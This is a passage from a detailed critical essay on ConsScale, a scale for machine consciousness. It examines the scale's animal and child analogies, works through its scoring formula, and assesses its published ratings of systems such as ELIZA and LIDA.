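| 7 Self-Conscious | Monkey | 1.5 years |
| 8 Empathic | Chimpanzee | 2 years |
| 9 Social | Human | 4 years |
| 10 Human-Like | Human | Adult |
| 11 Super-Conscious | None | None |

Arrabales Moreno and colleagues introduced these placements as an "illustrative analogy", and Conscious Robots is similarly tentative in its fuller descriptions, where fish "could be a plausible biological analogy" for level 4. The definitions in the thesis include no check of any animal against the skill list. When Arrabales Moreno raised the number of skills at level 3 from two to seven, he left the earthworm there without comment, although the level now required selecting relevant memories and deciding what to store. He was probably not rating the abilities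 of earthworms.

The table also leaves out much of the animal kingdom. Birds and insects have no level, although they appear in a chart in the first workshop paper, where Arrabales and colleagues arranged organisms by access and experience. Octopuses have no level either, though the same paper mentions research on consciousness in cephalopods, the group they belong to. The chart also includes living bacteria, while the table has only dead ones. A living bacterium can swim towards food by comparing the current concentration of a chemical with its concentration a few seconds earlier. It acts on a short memory as well as on its senses, which goes beyond the fixed reflexes of level 2.

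Monkeys are an awkward example for level 7. The reference test for that level is the mirror test. When Gordon Gallup introduced it in 1970, his chimpanzees recognised themselves but his monkeys did not. Most monkeys tested since have also failed, unless experimenters trained them first. Monkeys fit the level better as tool users, and the authors cite a study of monkeys learning a movement with a tool. "Quadruped mammal" is also a broad category that includes both mice and elephants, and in 2006 Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss reported that one of three elephants had passed the mirror test.

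The comparison with children matters more than the one with animals, because child development is one of the two supports for the order. Some of the ages fit the skills well. Many children begin to recognise themselves in a mirror at around 18 months, the age given for level 7. Other ages are hard to reconcile with the skills. A five-month-old baby, at level 4, usually cannot crawl, so it can follow or escape from a target only in the sense of looking towards it or away.

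Two findings from developmental psychology conflict with the order of the levels. Andrew Meltzoff showed in 1988 that many nine-month-old infants could watch an adult do something simple with an object and repeat it a day later. Learning by imitation is a level 8 skill, but these infants were at the age given for level 5, well before most children recognise themselves. Making new tools, also a level 8 skill, comes later than the age of two given in the table. Sarah Beck and colleagues reported in 2011 that few children between three and five thought of bending a pipe cleaner into a hook to lift a small bucket out of a tube, although most could do so after a demonstration.

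A defender could reply that nine-month-olds copy movements without seeing the adult as another self, and that a two-year-old can make some simpler tool. Either reply may be right, but each depends on interpreting the skill so that it appears at the expected age, and the definitions are short enough to allow this for almost any finding.

### Fish, crows and single cells

Researchers know far more about animal minds than they did when ConsScale's authors drew up the table. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness*, researchers studying animal cognition tended to avoid questions of consciousness for much of the twentieth century, but an interdisciplinary field has since emerged. Several of its results seem to conflict with ConsScale.

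An animal can have more skills than its place in the table implies without showing that the order of the levels is wrong. If a fish turned out to have every skill up to level 7, it would just be a bad example for level 4. The order would be wrong only if an animal had a higher-level skill but lacked a lower-level one.

The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. In 2019, Masanori Kohda and colleagues put a coloured mark under the skin of the throat, where the wrasse could see it only in a mirror. Three of four fish scraped their throats against a surface after looking at their reflections. After testing more fish, the team reported in 2022 that 17 of 18 had passed the test when the mark was brown, like a parasite, though none reacted to blue or green marks. In 2023, they found that wrasse used to mirrors attacked photographs of strangers but not photographs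 of themselves. The fish also left alone photographs that showed their own face on a stranger's body.

Gallup and other critics have questioned the result. A wrasse is strongly inclined to notice parasites, so seeing a brown spot might prompt it to scrape without realizing that the spot is on its own body. The photographs make that explanation less plausible, but a fish could still distinguish its own face from others without the explicit self-model that level 7 requires.

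If the wrasse does recognise itself, it has a level 7 skill, and "fish" is a poor example for level 4. This would challenge the fixed order only if the wrasse lacked some skill at level 4, 5 or 6, and nobody has tested it against the whole list. Its known behaviour suggests that it has several of these skills. Cleaner wrasse serve many client fish in turn, give priority to visitors who could go elsewhere, and cheat less when other potential clients are watching. This looks like managing several goals, a level 5 ability.

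New Caledonian crows pose a harder problem. Gavin Hunt reported in 1996 that they make hooked tools in the wild, and in 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik described a captive crow, Betty, that bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. Researchers later learned that other crows of the species routinely bend twigs, so Betty may have needed less insight than people first thought. In 2018, Auguste von Bayern and colleagues found that some crows could join short pieces into a tool long enough to reach food.

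Crows pose a difficulty for the scale's placement of skills, although its table includes no birds. Tool-making is at level 8, and Arrabales Moreno states that it requires both the ability to see others as selves and an up-to-date map of the body. Yet in 2005, Ben Kenward and colleagues reported that hand-reared young crows made and used tools without ever seeing it done. When Felipe Medina and colleagues showed mirrors to New Caledonian crows in 2011, the birds treated their reflections as other crows, though they could use a mirror to find hidden food.

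The crows may therefore have a level 8 skill without self-recognition at level 7. This is not proven, because an animal can fail to recognise itself in a mirror for reasons unrelated to its self-model, such as a poor understanding of mirrors. But if the order is right, tool-making should come with a model of oneself and others, and the young crows seem to have acquired the skill largely through an inherited disposition and individual practice. This is evidence against the order, at least for tool-making. Moving tool-making to another level would fix the list, but it would also mean admitting that the skill's position was never securely established.

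**Single cells** are the weakest of the three cases. The trumpet-shaped pond organism *Stentor* contracts when jolted, but does so less often if the jolts continue and do no harm. Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour showed in 2016 that a slime mould, a single giant cell with many nuclei, gradually stopped hesitating at a bridge laced with bitter but harmless quinine or caffeine. Both are examples of habituation, the simplest kind of learning, in which an organism responds less and less to something that proves unimportant.

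Habituation weakens an existing response, whereas level 3 requires an agent to learn new ones. In the 1950s, Beatrice Gelber reported that the single-celled *Paramecium* could learn to associate a wire with food. This would be closer to level 3 learning, but researchers have long disputed her results. Even if they hold, the cell would be a simpler example of level 3 than the earthworm. ConsScale requires a memory but not neurons, so learning in a single cell is compatible with both the order of the levels and the placements. It might even suit the scale's designers, who wanted a scale that did not depend on what an agent is made of.

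Brain injury offers a cleaner test of the fixed order than any of these animals. In 1963, Brenda Milner showed that patients with frontal lobe damage often keep sorting cards by the old rule after the rule has changed. Many of these patients can still recognise themselves, talk about their thoughts and understand what others know. If a patient has so much trouble switching that an evaluator marks CS 5,1 as absent, the cumulative rule puts that person at level 4, the same level as fish.

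Such a patient shows that some higher skills can survive the loss of a lower one. The patient presumably acquired those skills while the lower one was intact, so the case doesn't show whether anyone could build them in another order. But it is a reason not to use the nominal level as a summary of a mind. The authors reserve level 10 for a *healthy* adult, but machines have uneven abilities much more often than healthy adults do.

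### A ladder or a profile

Evolution is a poor basis for a fixed order of levels. Earthworms, fish and monkeys are living relatives of humans, not ancestors, and their lineages have been evolving for exactly as long as ours. The lineages of crows and humans split more than 300 million years ago, so tool-making probably arose separately in each. The authors can still say that humans are the only known example of *human* consciousness, but many of the individual skills can evolve by several routes, which do not all pass through the same stages.

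In 2016, the philosophers Tim Bayne and Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen made a more general objection to the idea of levels. They were writing about human conditions such as sleep, sedation and the states that follow a coma, which doctors often rank from less to more conscious. In their view, these conditions differ along several dimensions, such as which contents can enter consciousness and what the person can do with them. For example, a dreamer who has vivid experiences but poor judgement is not simply more or less conscious than a drowsy patient who follows instructions but notices little else.

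Philosophers have applied the same reasoning to animals. In 2020, Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton proposed five dimensions of animal consciousness, including the richness of perception, the richness of positive and negative evaluation, and the sense of self. Dung and Albert Newen (2023) likewise describe consciousness as a space with ten dimensions, each for a different aspect. They doubt that it is worth asking whether a mouse is more conscious than an octopus, though one can say in what respects each animal is ahead.

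By 2026, similar proposals existed for AI systems. One assesses awareness instead of consciousness. It defines awareness as a system's use of particular kinds of information to guide its behaviour, and assesses each kind separately. Metacognitive awareness concerns the system's own processing, uncertainty and performance, while agentive awareness concerns its goals and how its actions produce results. A system could do well on one and badly on the other, and neither would have to come first.

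An agent is clearly ahead of another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on some. But if each is better at something, they can't be ranked overall until somebody decides how much each dimension counts. The cumulative rule weights the dimensions in an extreme way, because skills above an agent's first gap don't count at all. In the thesis's example, agent A may surpass agent B in self-recognition, planning and several other respects, but a single missing skill at level 4 decides their ranking.

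The animals and patients above suggest that functions such as attention, tool use and the modelling of other minds also vary independently, at least to some extent. A defender of ConsScale would therefore gain little by objecting that much of this work on dimensions is about experience, on which the scale makes no claim.

The better reply is that the level is only part of a ConsScale rating. On the project's home page, Arrabales Moreno and colleagues call the rating a "multiple dimension assessment", made up of the level, a cognitive profile and a score. The profile is a radar or bar chart with one value, from 0 to 1, for each level from 2 to 11. Arrabales Moreno presents it as a way to keep detail that the single score loses. Agent A's profile would show full marks at levels 5, 6 and 7 and a dip at level 4, so a reader would see that "level 3" is a misleading description of the agent.

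This answers the objection that ConsScale hides uneven abilities. It does not answer the deeper objection that each dimension should stand for one aspect of a mind, as Bayne, Dung and the others want, because the chart's ten axes are the scale's ten levels. The level 4 axis combines attention, memory, evaluation, learning and planning, and the level 7 axis combines self-recognition with imagination and tool use. The value on each axis depends only on how many of that level's skills an agent has. An agent whose only level 7 skill is recognising itself therefore gets the same value on that axis as one whose only level 7 skill is learning to use tools.

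In his thesis, Arrabales Moreno arranges the abilities in four separate sequences (emotion, perception and action, theory of mind, and learning) before he combines them into levels. A chart with one axis for each sequence could give a better profile. It would still assume an order within each sequence, and the crows and the nine-month-olds suggest that even those orders are uncertain. But it could show an agent as advanced in learning and backward in theory of mind, and it would distinguish a tool-making crow from a fish that recognizes its own face.

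## How the score is calculated and how it behaves

The values on the axes of an agent's chart are also used to calculate its ConsScale Quantitative Score (CQS), a single number from 0 to 1000. Conscious Robots describes two uses for this score. Researchers can use it to compare systems, including those that fall between two levels. Programmers who evolve agents by selection could also use it as a fitness function, the measure by which they choose agents for the next generation.

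ConsScale's online calculator works out the score as the user ticks off an agent's skills. The link to it in Arrabales's post on the scale now leads to a page for discontinued resources, but the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

### The three steps

The evaluator first works out a level score, L<sub>i</sub>, for each level i from 2 to 11. If the agent has none of the skills at a level, its score there is 0. Otherwise the formula is:

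L<sub>i</sub> = ((n<sub>i</sub> + J − J<sub>i</sub>) / J)³

Here n<sub>i</sub> is the number of skills the agent has at level i, and J<sub>i</sub> is the number of skills that ConsScale lists for that level. J is the largest number of skills at any level, which in version 2 is the 10 at level 4. The result lies between 0 and 1, and an agent with every skill at a level gets 1. Levels −1, 0 and 1 have no skills and always score 0.

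The term J − J<sub>i</sub> makes up for some levels having fewer skills than others. Level 5, for example, has five skills, so the evaluator adds five to the agent's count before dividing by 10.

The second step combines the ten level scores into the Cumulative Level Score (CLS). The evaluator divides each level score by i − 1, squares the result and adds everything up:

CLS = (L<sub>2</sub>/1)² + (L<sub>3</sub>/2)² + (L<sub>4</sub>/3)² + … + (L<sub>11</sub>/10)²

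Completing level 2 adds 1 to the total, level 3 adds 1/4, level 4 adds 1/9, and so on down to 1/100 for level 11. An agent with every skill has a CLS of 1.549768.

The last step turns the CLS into the final score:

CQS = (exp(CLS⁵ / K) − 1) / 10, with K = 0.97062765

The expression exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

The next table gives the results for the reference agents, which have every skill up to a given level and none above it.

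| Level | Added to the CLS by this level | CLS | CQS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Reactive | 1 | 1.000 | 0.18 |
| 3 Adaptive | 1/4 | 1.250 | 2.22 |
| 4 Attentional | 1/9 | 1.361 | 12.21 |
| 5 Executive | 1/16 | 1.424 | 41.23 |
| 6 Emotional | 1/25 | 1.464 | 101.08 |
| 7 Self-Conscious | 1/36 | 1.491 | 200.03 |
| 8 Empathic | 1/49 | 1.512 | 341.45 |
| 9 Social | 1/64 | 1.527 | 524.54 |
| 10 Human-Like | 1/81 | 1.540 | 745.74 |
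| 11 Super-Conscious | 1/100 | 1.550 | 1000.00 |

### A worked example

One of the authors' own game bots has every skill at levels 2 and 3, six of the ten skills at level 4, and none at higher levels.

1. Levels 2 and 3 are complete, so L<sub>2</sub> = 1 and L<sub>3</sub> = 1. At level 4, L<sub>4</sub> = ((6 + 10 − 10) / 10)³ = 0.6³ = 0.216. All the other level scores are 0.
2. CLS = 1² + (1/2)² + (0.216/3)² = 1 + 0.25 + 0.005184, or about 1.255.
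3. The fifth power of the CLS is about 3.116. Dividing by K gives 3.210, and exp(3.210) is about 24.78. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 10 gives a CQS of 2.38.

The six skills at level 4 have raised the score by only 0.16, from 2.22. With the remaining four, the agent would score 12.21.

Conscious Robots counts an agent's skills at a level only if the agent also has the architectural components for that level, a condition that does not appear in the formula. The project's raters did not always apply this condition. They gave a bot for Unreal Tournament 2004 a score of 2.69 and credited it with skills at levels 4 and 5, although their list of its components includes no attention mechanism. Under the condition, those skills would not count, and the bot would score 2.22. Even without the condition, the listed skills give only 2.62. The missing 0.07 is about what one more skill at level 6 would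 add, so the list may be incomplete.

### Why the formula has this shape

The cube in the first step makes the last skills at a level with many skills worth more than the first ones. At level 4, an agent's level score is 0.001 with one skill, 0.125 with five and 0.729 with nine. The tenth skill adds another 0.271. Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis (2009), in *Assessing and Characterizing the Cognitive Power of Machine Consciousness Implementations*, explain this as synergy between skills, where each new skill contributes more when the agent already has others at that level. For instance, a robot that can already pick out a target has more use for the ability to plan.

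The second step strengthens the effect by squaring the level scores. An agent with half of the level 4 skills gets less than 2% of what the complete level would add to its CLS.

The divisors in the second step give higher levels less weight, and level 2 alone accounts for almost two thirds of the maximum CLS. Arrabales and colleagues wanted to prevent an agent from making up for poor results at low levels with good results at high ones. In their view, for example, an agent that does well at levels 5 and 6 but poorly below them should not get a very high score.

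The CLS would make a poor final score because its values for the upper levels are so close together, from 1.49 for level 7 to 1.55 for level 11. The CQS uses an exponential to spread them out. From level 2 to level 3, the CLS rises by 0.25 and the CQS by about 2 points. From level 10 to level 11, the CLS rises by only 0.01, but the CQS by 254 points. Arrabales Moreno interprets this growth as the synergy that builds up as an agent integrates skills across levels. He also intends the score to favour agents that acquire their skills in ConsScale's order, so the score depends on the disputed argument that this order is right.

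This explains why the authors wanted a steep curve, but neither Conscious Robots nor the thesis explains why they used a cube in the first step, a square in the second and a fifth power in the third. Other powers would have kept the reference agents in the same order but changed the distances between them.

### Large and small levels

Except where a source is named, the results from here on are new calculations with the version 2 formula, not published findings.

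If an agent has at least one of the skills at a level but lacks m of them, the formula for its level score reduces to L<sub>i</sub> = (1 − m/J)³. An agent that lacks one skill therefore gets 0.729 whether it has nine skills out of ten or one out of two.

Arrabales Moreno wanted the level score to show how far an agent fulfils a level regardless of how many skills that level has. The formula achieves this for complete and empty levels only. With half the skills at level 4, an agent gets 0.125. With half the skills at level 9, which has four, it gets 0.512. The difference is greatest for an agent's first skill at a level:

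| Skills at the level | Level score with one skill | Levels of this size in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.064 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.216 | 5, 6, 8 |
| 4 | 0.343 | 9, 10 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 11 |

At levels with fewer skills, this contradicts the idea of synergy. The four skills at level 9 add 0.343, 0.169, 0.217 and 0.271 in turn, so an agent gains most from the first, when it has no other skill at that level to combine it with. A simpler formula, the cube of n<sub>i</sub>/J<sub>i</sub>, would have avoided the problem, because the first of four skills would add only about 0.016.

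The oddity also affects the final score. A pure level 3 agent scores 2.22. If it already has the components for any skill added, a first skill at level 4 leaves the score at 2.22 to two decimal places, and six skills at level 4 raise it to 2.38. But the only skill at level 11, managing several streams of consciousness, raises it to 2.54. One skill at level 9, such as lying, adds slightly more than the first five skills at level 4.

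This would matter to a programmer who used the CQS as a fitness function, because an agent that had just completed level 3 would raise its score more by adding an isolated skill at level 5 or 9 than by starting on level 4, which the authors recommend building next. Following their order gives the larger gain only once an agent has most of a level's skills.

### When the score and the level disagree

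Arrabales Moreno writes in his thesis that an agent's level can be deduced from its score. For example, he concludes that an agent scoring 2.83, which lies between 2.22 and 12.21, is at level 3 and has some higher skills. The method works for agents that complete each level before starting the next. It can fail for other agents, because an agent that lacks some lower-level skills can gain more from higher-level ones than it loses from the missing ones.

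A single missing skill can make an agent's nominal level differ from the level that matches its score in the reference table. For example, an agent that has every skill at levels 2, 3 and 5 but only nine of the ten at level 4 has a nominal level of 3. It scores about 14.7, which corresponds to level 4 in the table.

The disagreement can be much larger. The next table shows the effect of removing a single skill from the reference agent at level 10, which scores 745.74.

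| Level of the missing skill | Nominal level | CQS (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Below 2 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 2 | 40 |
| 4 | 3 | 182 |
| 5 | 4 | 330 |
| 6 | 5 | 439 |
| 7 | 6 | 515 |
| 8 | 7 | 567 |
| 9 | 8 | 604 |
| 10 | 9 | 632 |

An agent that lacks one skill at level 4 has a nominal level of 3 but a score between the reference scores for levels 6 and 7. Similarly, the cumulative rule puts the patient with frontal lobe damage at level 4, but if task switching is the only skill this person lacks, the score is about 330, close to the reference score for level 8. The score seems to describe such a patient better than the level does.

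A score sets an upper limit on an agent's level, because no agent can score less than the reference agent at its own nominal level. A score of 2.83 therefore rules out level 4 and above, but not level 2. An agent with one of the two skills at level 3 and all the skills at levels 2, 4 and 5 has a nominal level of 2 and scores about 4.9.

The first row of the table is the strangest because level 2 has only one skill, fixed reflexes, yet an agent without it loses 1 from its CLS. The other levels add at most 0.55 in total, which becomes very small when raised to the fifth power. An agent with all 43 other skills would score about 0.005, while a robot that only backs away from obstacles scores 0.18.

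This case could arise if an engineer built a robot that learns all its responses from experience, with none fixed in advance. Read literally, CS 2,1 requires *fixed* responses, so an evaluator would have to mark it as absent. Even if the robot could hold conversations and design tools, it would score lower than the simple one. A sensible evaluator would presumably credit the robot with reflexes anyway, but the whole score would then depend on a generous reading of one line.

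For gaps at higher levels, by contrast, the formula does too little to enforce the authors' order. Arrabales Moreno writes that the CLS penalises agents that satisfy a level without meeting all the requirements below it, and favours agents that follow the full progression, even if they have fewer high-level skills. His example is again agent A, which has a gap at level 4 but completes levels 5 to 7, and agent B, which completes level 4 and stops there.

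Agent B scores 12.21. Agent A would score 200.03 with a complete level 4, but it scores about 58 if it lacks one of the ten skills at that level and about 17 if it lacks them all. Agent A always scores higher than agent B, even though its nominal level is lower, because levels 5, 6 and 7 together add 0.130 to the CLS, more than the 0.111 that level 4 adds.

Which ranking is better depends on the purpose. An evaluator who rejects the fixed order will probably prefer the score, since agent A can do much more, while one who accepts it should go by the level. Either way, the evaluator needs to report both numbers because they measure different things.

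### What the points mean

The constants a and K in the last step, (exp(CLS⁵/K) + a) / 10, were chosen so that scores run from 0 to 1000. The score must be 0 when the CLS is 0, which gives a = −1. It must be 1000 when the CLS is at its maximum of 1.549768, so exp(1.549768⁵/K) must equal 10,001, which gives K = 0.97062765.

This calculation uses no measurements, whether of real agents' performance or animals' abilities, and no expert judgements. The eight decimal places of K show only how precisely the equation was solved.

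A different end point would have changed almost every score. If ConsScale had stopped at level 10 and given that level 1000 points, the reference agent at level 7 would score about 257 instead of 200 with the same abilities. Ratios between scores are equally arbitrary. The reference agent at level 10 scores about 18 times as much as the one at level 5, but this does not make it 18 times as conscious or as capable at any task. In 2010, Arrabales Moreno and colleagues fairly described the result as an "orientative numerical score", or rough guide.

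The score also depends heavily on how an evaluator decides borderline cases. In his thesis, Arrabales Moreno gives the example of a robot that recognises itself in a mirror 70% of the time, and says that turning such a result into a yes or no makes the measure ambiguous.

Suppose such a robot has every other skill up to level 7 and none above. If the evaluator accepts 70% as self-recognition, the robot is at level 7 and scores 200. If not, it is at level 6 and scores about 144. Arrabales Moreno suggests giving partial credit, or using fuzzy logic, which lets a statement be partly true. Counting self-recognition as 0.7 of a skill would give the robot about 178 points. The evaluator would still have to decide whether success in 70% of trials deserves 70% of the credit.

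### The radar chart

Arrabales and colleagues proposed the radar chart in their 2009 paper on cognitive power. The chart shows each level score separately, whereas the CLS and the CQS each combine the level scores into one value. The evaluator marks each level score on its own axis, from 0 at the centre to 1 at the rim, and joins the marks.

Two agents with different skills can have almost the same score. An agent with every skill at levels 2 and 3 and nine of the ten at level 4 has twelve skills and scores about 5.1. An agent with every skill at levels 2, 3 and 5 but none at level 4 has eight skills and scores about 5.4. The difference is visible on a chart of the levels, where the first agent has a long mark at level 4 and none at level 5, and the second has the reverse.

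The 2009 chart covers levels 2 to 10. Arrabales and colleagues left out the three lowest levels and level 11 because they thought these would add little. The reference agent at level 10 therefore fills the whole chart, although its score is 745.74, not 1000.

They compared the chart to a clock face on which the hour hand shows the progress of machine consciousness. They roughly estimated that the systems of the time lay mostly within the first three hours, or about levels 2 to 4, and that future systems would begin to fill the left half. They also noted that a learning agent's profile changes over time, so an evaluator could follow its development with a series of charts.

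The thesis adds a bar chart, with level 2 at the bottom and the higher levels above it. Arrabales Moreno finds that it shows the hierarchy of levels better than the radar chart and makes it easier to compare several agents. It also avoids a distortion in the radar chart, where a complete level between two empty ones appears as a thin spike enclosing no area, so an agent with scattered abilities can seem to have fewer than it does.

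However, both charts show the level scores, so they have the same problem with small levels. An agent with half the skills at level 4 has a mark an eighth of the way along that axis, while an agent with half the skills at level 9 has one just past the middle. A reader might therefore be misled by taking a mark halfway along any axis to mean half the skills. To compare an agent's strengths at different levels, a reader also needs the list of skills.

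### The score in version 3

The thesis keeps the three formulas, the constants and the reference scores of version 2. The reference scores could stay the same because a complete level always has a level score of 1, whatever skills it contains. Scores for agents with incomplete levels did change.

The redistribution of skills can lower a robot's score. A robot that drops from level 3 to level 2 because it cannot select information now has only two of the seven skills at level 3. If it has no skills above level 3, its score falls from 2.22 to 0.18.

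The other reason is that J is the size of the largest level. After five skills moved from level 4 to level 3, the largest level was level 7, with eight skills, so J fell from 10 to 8. Four of the five scores that the thesis gives for existing systems support this reading, because they fit a J of 8 and not 10. The fifth score fits neither value.

A smaller J increases the penalty for each missing skill. An agent that lacks one skill at a level gets 0.670 for that level in version 3, compared with 0.729 in version 2. An agent with every skill up to level 10 except one at level 4 scores about 145 in version 3, compared with 182 in version 2. The penalty increases even at a level whose skills did not change, because it depends on the number of skills in the level that has the most. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable unless every level is either complete or empty in both.

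## Ratings of programs and robots from their design documents

Both versions of the formula start from a list of the agent's skills, so a score is only as accurate as that list. In a standard rating, an evaluator draws up the list by inspecting and testing a working agent. In a simplified rating, the evaluator infers the skills from a description of the agent. The project's published ratings of other researchers' systems are simplified ratings.

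### What each procedure demands

A standard rating needs a working agent and a setting to test it in, such as a particular game. The evaluator examines the implementation to see which architectural components the agent has, then designs and runs tests for the cognitive skills.

The skills are so general that their meaning depends on the setting. Arrabales Moreno gives the example of selecting relevant motor information. For a bot in a shooting game, he takes this to mean rejecting actions that don't suit the situation, such as firing at walls while running from an enemy. For a robot that has to knock something over, it could mean favouring arm movements towards the object. An evaluator has to interpret every skill on the list this way, which takes a lot of work.

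A simplified rating needs only a detailed description of the system. The evaluator ticks off the skills that the design seems to provide and gets a level, a chart and a score within seconds. This works even for an unbuilt machine, so an engineer could use it to compare designs. If the machine is supposed to learn over a period, the evaluator rates the abilities it should have at the end.

The authors call the result "just a vast approximation (and probably too optimistic)", and want to confirm it with a standard rating once there is a working agent. The result is probably too optimistic because designers describe what they want a system to do and can't list failures they haven't discovered yet.

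### How ConsScale fares on its authors' requirements

Arrabales and colleagues presented ConsScale as addressing only two of their six requirements: a graded result and several dimensions. The table compares both procedures against all six.

| Requirement | Standard rating | Simplified rating |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to any hardware or technology | Yes | Yes |
| Applies to any problem domain | Partly: the skills are general, but each domain needs its own tests | Yes |
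| Takes a reasonable time to compute | Yes for the score, but the tests take much longer | Yes |
| Yields a level and a number | Yes | Yes |
| Describes several dimensions | Partly: the chart has one axis per level | Partly, for the same reason |
| Covers inner machinery as well as behaviour | Mostly | No: the evaluator has only a description |

The last requirement is probably the most important for machines, because behaviour is only indirect evidence of consciousness and an observer may be unable to tell an intentional act from a reflex. Arrabales and colleagues compared inspecting the machinery to the brain scans that doctors use to supplement bedside tests.

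A standard rating meets much of this requirement, because the evaluator inspects the components and tests the skills. But the requirement also covers how a system processes information, which ConsScale does not measure. Arrabales Moreno contrasts his scale with Φ, Giulio Tononi's measure of how far a system integrates information, and writes that a complete evaluation would have to combine the two approaches. A simplified rating meets less of the requirement, because the evaluator observes no behaviour and the components may exist only in the design documents.

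The second and sixth requirements are hard to meet together. Testing an agent requires choosing a setting, and Arrabales Moreno concludes that standard ratings allow an accurate comparison only between agents designed for the same setting. Comparing a chatbot with a robot requires simplified ratings, which ignore how difficult the setting is. Choosing a sensible move in a game counts as much as choosing an arm movement for a physical robot, even if the arm movement takes far more engineering. An agent also gets no extra credit for being able to work in several settings.

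### The four ratings

The project rated four systems by other researchers. The oldest is ELIZA, Weizenbaum's chatbot. Another is an architecture for "functional imagination" that Hugo Gravato Marques and Owen Holland developed for CRONOS, a robot with a humanlike body, and its simulated counterpart SIMNOS. Before acting, the robot simulates its possible actions and what its sensors would register, and uses the results to choose what to do.

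LIDA is a broad model of cognition by Stan Franklin and colleagues. It draws mainly on Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, which holds that a content is conscious when it wins access to a shared workspace and reaches many specialised processes from there. The fourth system is Pentti Haikonen's design for a machine with electronic neurons that learn by association. Nobody had fully implemented LIDA or Haikonen's machine at the time.

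| System | Skills credited (version 2) | Level | CQS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | CS 2,1; CS 4,1 to 4,3; CS 9,3 | 2 Reactive | 0.18 |
| Functional imagination on CRONOS/SIMNOS | All at levels 2 to 4; CS 7,6 | 4 Attentional | 12.24 |
| LIDA | All at levels 2 to 6; CS 7,6 | 6 Emotional | 101.36 |
| Haikonen's architecture | All at levels 2 to 6; CS 7,1 to 7,4; CS 9,3 | 6 Emotional | 114.16 |

The version 2 formula reproduces all four scores to within a hundredth of a point. Under this formula, skills above an agent's level can add very little to its score. Imagination (CS 7,6), the whole purpose of Marques and Holland's architecture, adds only about 0.03 to the 12.21 points for a complete level 4.

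The raters considered this architecture very promising because they thought it could score much higher once it could switch between tasks. By the formula, task switching alone would raise the score only to about 12.9. The robot would need all five skills at level 5 to reach about 41.

The raters again ignored the project's condition that a skill counts only if the agent has the components for the skill's level. They listed no attention mechanism for ELIZA and no model of the self for the other three systems. If they had applied the condition, ELIZA would have kept only its reflexes, and the other three would have lost every skill above their nominal level. LIDA and Haikonen's architecture would then have tied at 101.08, because their scores differ only in skills that the condition excludes.

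### ELIZA

ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. If a user mentioned her mother, its keyword rules might produce a request to say more about her family. ELIZA's typed input and output take the place of a robot's sensors and motors.

The credit for fixed reflexes fits ELIZA well. The three credits at level 4 are for selecting relevant sensory, motor and remembered information. ELIZA presumably earned them by choosing a keyword and a reply, and by returning to an earlier remark when it found no keyword. This selection is limited, since the programmer had ranked the keywords in advance.

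The raters used the doubtful credit for CS 9,3, the accurate report of mental content, to illustrate a strength of the scale. They thought it did not matter how well formed ELIZA's replies were, because no suitable combination of lower abilities produced what it reported. They thought the score of 0.18 reflected this fairly.

ELIZA's low score is certainly right, but it results from lacking both level 3 skills and most of the others, not from the emptiness of its report. ELIZA scores 0.18 with or without CS 9,3, which adds only about 0.003 points. If a programmer gave it the two level 3 skills, so that it learned new responses and adapted them to its own state, its score would rise to about 2.28. It would still be credited with CS 9,3, although its reports might be no more genuine than before.

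Crediting a skill on doubtful evidence distorts the score more for systems higher on the scale. The same skill adds almost 5 points to the score of Haikonen's architecture, where the evidence is a design for a machine that might one day report its thoughts.

The chart may be more useful than the score here. Arrabales Moreno writes that an isolated high-level skill can indicate a system built for one narrow task, or behaviour that a programmer scripted to fool other tests. His example is an agent that recognises its own image only because somebody programmed it to. ELIZA's chart has a mark at level 9 and nothing at levels 5 to 8, which is a reason for an evaluator to look more closely but would not prove a trick, because real abilities can be uneven, as they are in patients with brain injuries.

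### Why unbuilt machines outscored working ones

LIDA scored about eight times as much as the architecture that ran on CRONOS, but the scores are little help in judging which was the better machine. Marques and Holland had concentrated on one ability and made it work, while LIDA was a theory of cognition as a whole that included attention, emotion, several goals and much else. A simplified rating gives full credit for each of these even if nobody has built it, so ambitious designs tend to score higher than modest working machines.

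A high score based on design documents can also drop sharply if just one credit is wrong. LIDA needs all 23 skills at levels 2 to 6 to be at level 6. If a test showed that it lacked one of the ten skills at level 4, its nominal level would fall to 3 and its score to about 32. If each of the 23 credits had, say, a 95% chance of being confirmed by a proper test, and these chances were independent, LIDA would have only about a 31% chance of keeping its level. The chances would not really be independent, but the full set of credits is clearly much less secure than any one of them.

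In August 2008, Arrabales Moreno and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, most existing agents fell between levels 2 and 4. They left open whether any belonged at level 5 or higher, though they believed the technology of the time could produce such agents. They did not identify a sample of agents behind their estimate of levels 2 to 4, so it is best read as an informed impression.

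The two working systems in the table, ELIZA at level 2 and the imagination architecture at level 4, are both within that range. LIDA and Haikonen's architecture are above it, but their ratings are forecasts based on designs, so they do not contradict an estimate about existing agents. In his thesis, Arrabales Moreno expected that standard ratings of the systems would give good results only at the lower levels.

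Arrabales and colleagues said that if a measure gave high scores to machines that failed to show the expected conscious behaviour, researchers would have to revise the hypotheses behind it. This rule is sensible, but researchers can't apply it to the two machines with the highest ratings because they don't exist, so those ratings are the least useful for correcting the scale.

Arrabales Moreno argued from the ratings that the order of the levels agrees with the engineering constraints found in the main implementations, because higher functions require the lower ones. LIDA and Haikonen's machine fit the order best, but they are poor evidence of engineering constraints because their designers had not yet completed them. The imagination architecture did run on a robot, and its version 2 rating included a skill at level 7 but none at level 5 or 6. If that rating is right, it counts against the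 strict order.

### Would a second rater agree?

The project that developed the scale also carried out these ratings. Arrabales Moreno knew several of the designers. He had spent time at Nokia's research centre in Helsinki with Haikonen's help and at the University of Sussex with Holland's, and he consulted Franklin about LIDA. He was therefore better informed than someone who had only the design documents, but he was not an independent judge.

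By 2011, he had rated all four systems again, using the version 3 skill list. Their levels stayed the same and their scores hardly moved:

| System | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 0.18 | 0.19 |
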